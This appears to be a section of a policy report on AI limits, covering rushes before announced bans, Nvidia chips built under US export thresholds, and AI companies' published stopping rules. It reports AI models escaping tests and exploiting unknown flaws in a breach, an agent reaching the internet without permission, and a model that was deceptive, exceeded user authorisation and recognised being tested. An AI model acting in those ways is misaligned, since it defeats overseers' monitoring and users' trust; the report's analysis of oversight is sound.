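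Private firms also run most leading AI projects. Saddam could put thousands of people to work on a secret bomb during a war, whereas a company has to satisfy investors, might lose customers, and can go to court instead of hiding. The nuclear cases therefore probably exaggerate the danger that a company would defy a domestic shutdown order. They are a better guide to threats from abroad, because a company facing foreign sabotage would turn to its own government for protection, which might then turn a commercial project into a military one.

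France could have halted Iraq's Osirak reactor by withholding fuel, an arrangement Iraq had accepted when it bought the reactor. A company that rents its computing power is similarly dependent on its supplier. A cut-off the customer agreed to in advance is less provocative than an air strike, although the customer may, like Iraq, start looking for a source of its own.

The most important difference between nuclear programmes and AI may be that people can copy AI progress. A stock of enriched uranium is in one place at a time, and Syria couldn't replace a reactor that foreigners had engineered. An AI developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several countries and restart on other machines, and a rival that has learned or stolen the method can continue even if the original project never recovers. An attack that would have ended a small nuclear programme might therefore only interrupt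 an AI project, while giving everyone who worked on it the same reason for secrecy that Saddam had in 1981.

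## Can announcing a limit speed up what it is meant to stop?

Israel's explanation for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started up gave other governments a reason to finish their own reactors quickly. Announcing a limit on frontier AI might likewise give a developer with a half-trained model a reason to finish training quickly. Developers might also build systems just below the limit that are almost as dangerous as those above it. Developers who knew about the limit in advance could do either without breaking any rule.

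### When hurrying pays

Suppose a developer is working on a model that will be worth 10 once finished. At its normal pace, it needs another year. It can finish in six months if it rents extra computing power and cuts its safety tests short, but this costs 3. The government has decided to ban such models nine months from now.

If a government keeps a planned ban secret, a developer building a frontier AI system carries on at its normal pace and the ban stops it before it finishes. If the government announces the ban, what the developer does depends on whether there is grandfathering, an exemption for anything finished before the ban takes effect.

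| Terms of the announced ban | Result of hurrying | Result of not hurrying | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models are exempt | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | Rushes, and keeps the model |
| Finished models are not exempt | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | Doesn't rush |

With the exemption, announcing the ban leads the developer to build a model that a secret ban would have prevented, and probably to test it less. Without the exemption, announcing the ban works at least as well as keeping it secret, and the developer can stop early and spend its money on something else.

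Developers usually can't be sure that a proposed ban will become law. If the chance is p, carrying on at the normal pace is worth 10(1 − p) on average. Hurrying to qualify for the exemption is worth 7 whether or not the ban passes, so it is the better choice when p is above 0.3. A more believable ban therefore makes a developer more likely to hurry, whereas a more believable threat in the earlier deterrence formula made it more likely to hold back.

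The developer may also have to guess whether there will be an exemption. If it puts the chance of one at e, hurrying pays when

p × e × 10 > 3

If the ban is certain, e only has to be above 0.3. A government that says nothing about finished models could therefore set off a rush among companies that expect to win an exemption by lobbying.

Ruling out an exemption isn't always enough either. A developer that finishes in six months has three months of sales before the ban begins, and if those bring in more than 3, hurrying is still profitable. It could also publish the model's weights, after which no ban could recall every copy. The government could remove most of the temptation by exempting only models already finished when it announces the ban. But officials would have to decide when a model counts as finished, which is difficult because developers keep refining models after training. A leak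 before the announcement would also bring the rush back.

Still, there are good reasons to grandfather existing models. Hospitals and businesses may depend on them, and companies will probably oppose a law less strongly if they can keep what they have already built.

### Landowners who cut their trees first

The best measurements of this kind of rush come from American forests. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from damaging an endangered animal's habitat, but only once the animal lives on their land. Until then, owners whose trees might attract one can legally fell them and avoid the restriction entirely.

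*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pine trees. Guidelines from 1985 required a private landowner to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Protecting 200 acres could mean giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000. The paper's model gives the same kind of condition as the example above: the owner cuts early if the chance of restriction, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the cost of cutting early.

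Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between the surveys. Lueck and Michael estimated each owner's risk of restriction by counting the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, and controlled for the age, species and value of the trees.

The estimated chance that an owner would harvest a 50-year-old stand rose from 44 per cent with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles to 51 per cent with 171. Owners in the areas with the most woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael estimate that owners felled between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine to avoid the Act, enough to house 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. The effect wasn't statistically significant for colonies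 within 5 miles, perhaps because restrictions already prevented some owners that close from cutting.

A rise of 7 percentage points means most owners did what they would have done anyway. The study also compares owners who faced different risks under the same law, so it doesn't show what happened when officials announced something new. Other cases come closer to showing this. Lueck and Michael mention that when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much in a few months as they usually did in a year. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that development sped up directly after events likely to worry owners of habitat land, and that overall it happened about a year earlier. Land that might be habitat also lost value when officials published the habitat map.

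The rush can also fade. In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted guidance that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect. In 1995 it also began promising no further restrictions to owners who looked after the woodpeckers they already had. The timing suggests that a smaller penalty and a believable assurance made landowners less inclined to cut early, though other things may have changed too. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, the Act reduced logging. The managers there had no private profit to protect, so a government AI laboratory might also react differently from a company.

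### Buying chips before the rules arrive

The closest AI evidence concerns the chips that developers need. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and some of the machines that make them. Companies asked the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, for more notice so that they could learn to comply. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau agreed that notice reduces confusion, but said that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

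When the bureau tightened the rules in October 2023, it planned to give 30 days' notice. About a week later it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that the new requirement already applied to the most powerful data-centre chips, according to TMTPost.

Buyers can stockpile before a limit is announced if they guess it is coming. In August 2024, Yang, Potkin and Freifeld's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. They had been buying more since early that year, and China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. The United States restricted the memory in December. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* says the plans leaked nearly six months earlier, but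 the extra buying had started before the leak, so the leak can't explain all of it.

Yang and colleagues' sources couldn't easily estimate the volume or value of the memory the companies put aside. Most of the demand was for a type two generations behind the best. Some of it was probably ordinary demand, because American AI companies had already booked the other manufacturers' capacity.

The figures for processors are larger. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported that the three companies wanted a million H20s and had begun preparing the year before. Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion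 Of NVIDIA’s H20* put their orders at more than $12 billion. The United States cut off shipments in April. These are orders rather than deliveries, and the companies were expanding their data centres anyway, so the totals overstate how much the threat of a ban added.

The evidence on chipmaking equipment is weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says that early signs of new controls, and temporary licences issued afterwards, may have let Chinese firms stockpile the equipment. But direct American exports of it to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.2 billion in 2024. These figures exclude American sales through other countries and Chinese purchases from Japanese and Dutch manufacturers, so they don't rule out a stockpile.

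Chips already in China were exempt in practice because the United States couldn't take them back and they had no remote off switch. A government that announced a future cap on computing power would face the same problem. Developers could buy as many chips as possible before the cap began, and some would end up with more than they would have bought without the cap.

Stockpiling can also be wasteful. By August 2025 the US government had approved H20 sales to China again, so companies that rushed to stockpile chips in the spring had paid to get ahead of a ban that lasted a few months.

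### A halt that traders can see coming

A published limit can also be reached sooner if people's reactions to it help to trigger it. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to calm down. China introduced one in January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in the main share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent ended it for the day. Trading stopped on two of the first four days, according to MIT Sloan, and the authorities quickly abolished the system.

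*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by the economist Hui Chen and colleagues, models how this could happen. Some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to buy more shares. If prices fall, they can normally sell and repay their loans, but they can't do so while trading is halted. An investor who has bought $100 of shares with $80 of borrowed money would lose their own $20 if the shares lost 20 per cent of their value during a halt.

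In the model, these investors therefore reduce their borrowing when a halt looks likely. They have to sell to more pessimistic investors, who will buy only at a lower price. The sales push the price towards the threshold and make it swing more widely, which makes a halt even more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because share prices were already falling and might have reached the thresholds anyway. The design may have made things worse, because the second threshold was only two percentage points below the first. After a pause, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do it immediately.

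Research on circuit breakers has produced mixed results, according to a review from the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. Markets seldom reach the thresholds, so researchers have few real halts to study and much of their work is theoretical. Models that focus on how prices move near a threshold tend to predict a magnet effect, but some with more realistic assumptions don't. Most results suggest that halts make markets less efficient, though in some cases a limit on price movements benefits society. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) supports having circuit breakers, but only for use as a last resort.

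For AI, the magnet effect would matter most if one developer's progress could trigger a limit on everyone. Suppose governments announced that they would freeze all large training runs as soon as any company fully automated its AI research. A company six months away from a valuable model would have reason to hurry to finish it before someone else triggered the freeze. If it used more automation to save time, it would bring the freeze closer and give its rivals more reason to hurry too. A limit on each company's own models wouldn't create this loop, though companies could still rush to finish work before the limit applied.

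### Did the 2026 bills cause a rush?

Developers have had months of warning about the bills described at the start of this report, but it is unclear whether any developer brought a release forward as a result. Release dates alone couldn't settle this, because leading companies release new models every few months anyway. Chip stockpiling appears in suppliers' order books, but evidence of a rushed model would mostly be in internal schedules and records of shortened tests, which companies rarely publish.

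The bills also give developers little reason to rush. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an off switch rather than ban systems, and it apparently has no exemption for systems finished earlier. California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement could give developers a stronger reason to rush if the state let them keep using systems built before the cap.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

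Chip controls also show what happens when a limit is a published number. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Fast connections matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, which had the same processing performance but slower connections. A company spokesperson said the A800 "meets the US Government's clear test", according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of these chips to China, according to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*. DeepSeek used H800s to develop its AI.

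The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the chips Nvidia had designed to avoid its interconnect threshold could be nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had restricted. In October 2023 it therefore dropped that threshold, as CSET explains, and adopted two other measures.

- Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
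- Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops buyers from getting round the first limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips.

A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. For a second tier of chips, sellers must notify the government before exporting to China. This tier starts at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

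Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) took the new rule as a signal to chip designers not to bother making high-performance chips for China, because "The rules will catch up." But by November 2023, Nvidia had samples of three more chips for China, including the H20, and was about to start mass production, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*.

The H20 can do 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of 296 × 8 = 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. To avoid the second tier altogether, it also needed a density below 3.2, which at that performance requires more than 740 square millimetres of chip. The H20 appears to be a full-sized H100 with only 78 of its 144 processing units in use, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Switching off part of a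 large chip lowers its performance without making it smaller, so its density falls too.

| Chip | Rule it was designed for | Main specifications | What the US did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | Interconnect cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | Restricted it in October 2023 |
| H800 | October 2022 | Interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second, or about 300 in some reports | Restricted it in October 2023 |
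| H20 | October 2023 | Total processing performance 2,368; 96 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes per second; interconnect 900 gigabytes per second | Required a licence in April 2025, then approved sales by August |

The lower figure for the H800 comes from Reuters, as reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. The H20's interconnect is more than twice as fast as the A800's, because the government had stopped limiting interconnect speed. Nvidia also gave the H20 a lot of fast memory, which the 2023 rule didn't limit either. Memory is especially useful for running a finished model, and SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the three new chips did this over 20 per cent faster than the restricted H100.

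The thresholds did have some effect. A company that designs a chip to stay just within a limit is still obeying it, and China got much less processing power per chip from the H20 than from the A800. But by 2025 Huawei's own 910B chip, at 5,120, was well ahead of the H20 on this measure, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The controls have also given China another reason to make its own chips, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says they clearly accelerated its push for self-reliance.

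Designing chips to fit a limit defeats the limit's purpose when it is a poor measure of the danger. Nvidia could satisfy the 2022 rule by slowing a chip's connections while keeping most of its value for training. The 2023 rule measured usefulness for training better but did not account for usefulness for running models. Nvidia had about a year to sell the A800 before the first correction, and about a year and a half passed between the 2023 rule, which led to the H20, and the first restriction on that chip.

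AI developers could treat thresholds for models the same way. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as MIRI's draft does, a developer could train a model just below the limit and use more computing power to run it, since extra "thinking" can also improve a model's answers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could avoid the revenue threshold by keeping its most capable system for internal use.

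A published threshold can also become a poor guide to what is allowed if officials stop applying it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200's total processing performance is 15,840, more than three times the level that requires a full licence and almost seven times that of the H20. Nvidia hadn't sold any to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). But anyone who had spent two years designing around the threshold would now have to guess what the government would approve.

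### Would a vaguer limit work better?

Developers can't design a system to sit just below a limit if they don't know where it is, which is an argument for keeping the details vague. But they would then have to guess, and some would assume the worst.

Companies complained about this after the October 2022 chip rule. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule, and that firms without such experts would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by giving up legitimate trade. The bureau disagreed that the rule was that complex, but simplified the calculations and replaced a catch-all clause with a list of nine product categories. CSET notes that chip factories, which are liable if they "have knowledge" of a violation, often do far more checking than the regulations require.

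Extra caution may be worth the lost work if the danger is great enough. A vague limit does more harm when people can still act before it takes effect. In 2006 federal officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were looking for woodpecker habitat to protect, but hadn't yet said which land they would choose. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that residents feared restrictions on whole neighbourhoods and began cutting down mature pines. A finished map would have shown at least some of them that their land would not be restricted.

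Clear limits also let companies make long-term plans. A developer that knows which models will need a licence can decide whether to build one before spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and can prepare the required safeguards. If it expects the limit to move every time someone gets close, it has less reason to invest in complying and more reason to use the freedom it has now.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including staff at leading AI companies, academics and former company researchers. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over whether governments should set red lines for it.

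They also noted that a precise red line can fail to match the danger it stands for. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. A test score is easy to measure, but a harmless model could pass the test and a dangerous one could fail it. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract risk. This happened with Nvidia's chips, whose interconnect speed was easy to measure but turned out to be a poor guide to how useful they were for training AI.

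A former company researcher said that a red line could hold back beneficial work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another researcher thought any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI may pass it without anything terrible happening. A former company researcher defended red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule is easy to get round, but people can easily see whether officials are applying it fairly. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would involve the same trade-off.

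The interviews show what some well-informed people think, not how companies behave when they face a red line. Field and colleagues recruited through academic searches, conferences and personal contacts, and only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited took part, so the participants may not be typical. One researcher did most of the sorting of answers into themes, and an AI model helped classify participants' positions.

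Almost all the participants favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research. Developers would have less to gain from finishing early or staying under a threshold, at least if they had to report on every stage of their work. Officials would also see when a threshold no longer matched the danger. But a reporting duty wouldn't stop any development. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view also expected companies to use models that could speed up AI research only internally. A duty that began only when a company released a model would miss those systems and give companies another reason not to release them.

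## Do AI companies keep the stopping rules they publish?

AI companies have published rules for stopping their own work since 2023, and in 2026 some of those rules became hard to keep. A company that publishes such a rule threatens only itself. The rule matters only if, when it applies, managers stop work they would otherwise have continued.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish stopping rules, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would need. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

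In May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Companies have since published their own frameworks (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be sufficient during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders therefore decide whether the rule requires a delay that they would have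 to explain to investors.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. The first version provided for pausing development or deployment if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready.

### The cost of stopping alone

A company that stops while its rivals carry on may lose customers, staff and its lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs it 10 if it stops alone but only 2 if its rivals stop too, and that it puts the chance of their stopping at r. The pause then costs 10 − 8r on average. If avoiding the danger is worth 3 to the company and it has promised nothing, it stops only when

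10 − 8r < 3

so r has to be above 0.875. If it has published a rule, and expects to lose another 3 by breaking it, r only has to be above 0.5.

Someone has to impose that extra loss. Employees can resign, customers can leave, rivals can publicise the breach to both groups, and a court can fine the company if the law allows it. Investors might sue over a false statement, but they might prefer the company to break its promise and keep its lead. The company can avoid much of the loss by rewriting the rule before it applies.

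Some rules include exceptions that depend on what competitors do. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that it might adopt some of its measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. The companies are candid about competition in these clauses, but the clauses let the least careful developer free the others from their promises. A rival that wants everyone to slow down might also become more careful after reading them, because it would know that its own restraint affects what the others do.

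### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company had removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

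In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic may well be right about the effects of pausing alone, but its argument would apply equally at every future threshold as long as one serious competitor kept going. A company that accepts the argument can promise only to pause alongside others, and Anthropic had promised more than that in its 2023 policy. In the company's defence, keeping a pause clause that managers no longer meant to honour would have misled everyone who relied on it.

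Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in place by 8 July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own duties. Those duties include publishing risk reports, with sections on redaction and external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Outsiders may learn more about the risks than they did under the old policy, but they are less certain about what would make Anthropic stop.

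### What the state laws punish

Frameworks like these became a basis for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to GovAI, so promises that began as voluntary now have some legal force. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

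Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company at the law's threshold of $500 million a year. The fine alone would therefore give a company little reason to pause. A public lawsuit might be a stronger incentive, especially if it gave customers and shareholders evidence that the company had lied.

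New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law allows redactions, and the state can penalise false statements.

Neither law requires a company to promise to stop. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can lawfully drop a pause commitment if it does this. SB 53 might even discourage strong promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a lax one. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced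 the change.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators and published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains separate and includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. If OpenAI ignored its Critical threshold, a California court might first have to decide whether its commitment to that threshold was part of the framework the law enforces.

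SB 53 may also miss many important models, because it counts a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A single larger model brings a company under the law, but the duty to report on each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the smaller ones.

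### What made OpenAI stop in 2026

OpenAI kept its Critical threshold. In July 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face breach might already have crossed into a category in which OpenAI's policy was supposed to require a pause. Critical capability includes being able to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. The escaped models had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems, so the experts' concern was reasonable. But OpenAI hadn't declared either model Critical, and only OpenAI could make that decision.

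A stopping rule can't work unless the people in charge of it know when it has been triggered, and part of the trouble was that warnings didn't reach the right people. In late May an internal team saw an agent getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how serious this was, and the company restarted its hacking tests within days, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

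On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, another forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

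OpenAI's two-week pause is the best evidence that a published rule can make a company stop. OpenAI acted on preliminary results and cited the rule. But its models had also just broken into its own research systems, so it had good reason to repair them even without the rule. OpenAI later said it had paused in response to the breach, to harden its training infrastructure.

The rule also delayed Astra without blocking it. Fortune (2026) reported that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing a limited release, its first for a model at the Critical threshold. By then OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had reason to tighten the framework, because its monitoring hadn't covered the tests from which the models escaped. But a company that revises a threshold just after its model reaches it can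 also fit the new rule to the model it wants to sell.

### OpenAI's emergency pause

After the breach, OpenAI also announced a procedure for stopping a model that misbehaves during training or testing. Automated detectors watch the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it covers.

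The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. According to Nakanune.ru's *OpenAI призвала ограничить развитие "сверхразумного" ИИ* (2026), it has built a system called Control Room for emergency stops.

This rule is easier to follow than a capability threshold because it sets a deadline. If staff are still unsure when time runs out, the model stops. The rule's first known test went only moderately well. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If this was an alert of the most severe kind, staff took about two hours too long. OpenAI then suspended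 training, evaluations and some other uses of its most powerful models until it had added further precautions, a much broader pause than the procedure required.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but it was more deceptive. In tests, it sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, or went beyond what the user had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

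Jain cited the company's own standard for models it gives to users and didn't name a published threshold. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, but this model failed because of how it behaved. The decision therefore seems to have rested on internal judgement. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results is a bad product. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

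Since dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. It did so without an automatic pause rule. But when a company relies on judgement, outsiders see only the times it decided to pause, not the times managers considered stopping and went ahead. A published threshold at least lets outsiders ask whether the company has crossed it.

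### A limit for every company

If the problem is having to stop alone, companies could agree on shared limits. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The milestone for crossing them might be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

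Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and a lower figure is better. OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on a sample of its own code. That corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 per cent, for the correct next piece. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 per cent. At about 0.76, or 47 per cent, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*.

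Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman made the broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, which developers would raise as safety methods improved. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They suggest perplexity as one of several measures. The essay gives no numbers or penalties, so the rule it outlines is not yet specific enough for a developer to break.

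Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), offering to work on shared measures and publishing Anthropic's own loss figures in return. But Kaplan considers loss alone a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

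| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. A company near the limit could cut pretraining short and compensate with more reinforcement learning, much as Nvidia designed chips for China to stay within US export limits. Kaplan considers this dangerous in itself, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger recent models have also done somewhat better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, so a cap on pretraining might hold back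 the better-behaved models. But those results are harder to trust because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these weaknesses, including that developers use different data and that reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Under a limit based on loss alone, those models would have counted as nearly equal. OpenAI also measures its models on private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust its results.

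Kaplan would rather combine several checks. Developers would test finished models, measure how well they evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and let outside auditors work inside the company. They would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. This would cover systems that a company never releases, which most current rules handle badly. But a rule with five measures leaves more room for argument about whether a company has crossed the threshold.

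Another approach is to limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of this work that still applies when companies relabel their projects to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but companies would then have no reason to move computing power to safety research.

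### Does one company's promise move another?

Companies do respond to each other's statements. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, and Altman publicly agreed. Pachocki published his figures in November, although he had admitted that doing so would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and Anthropic responded with its own 12 days later. Exchanging this data was a real concession, but a much smaller one than stopping would be.

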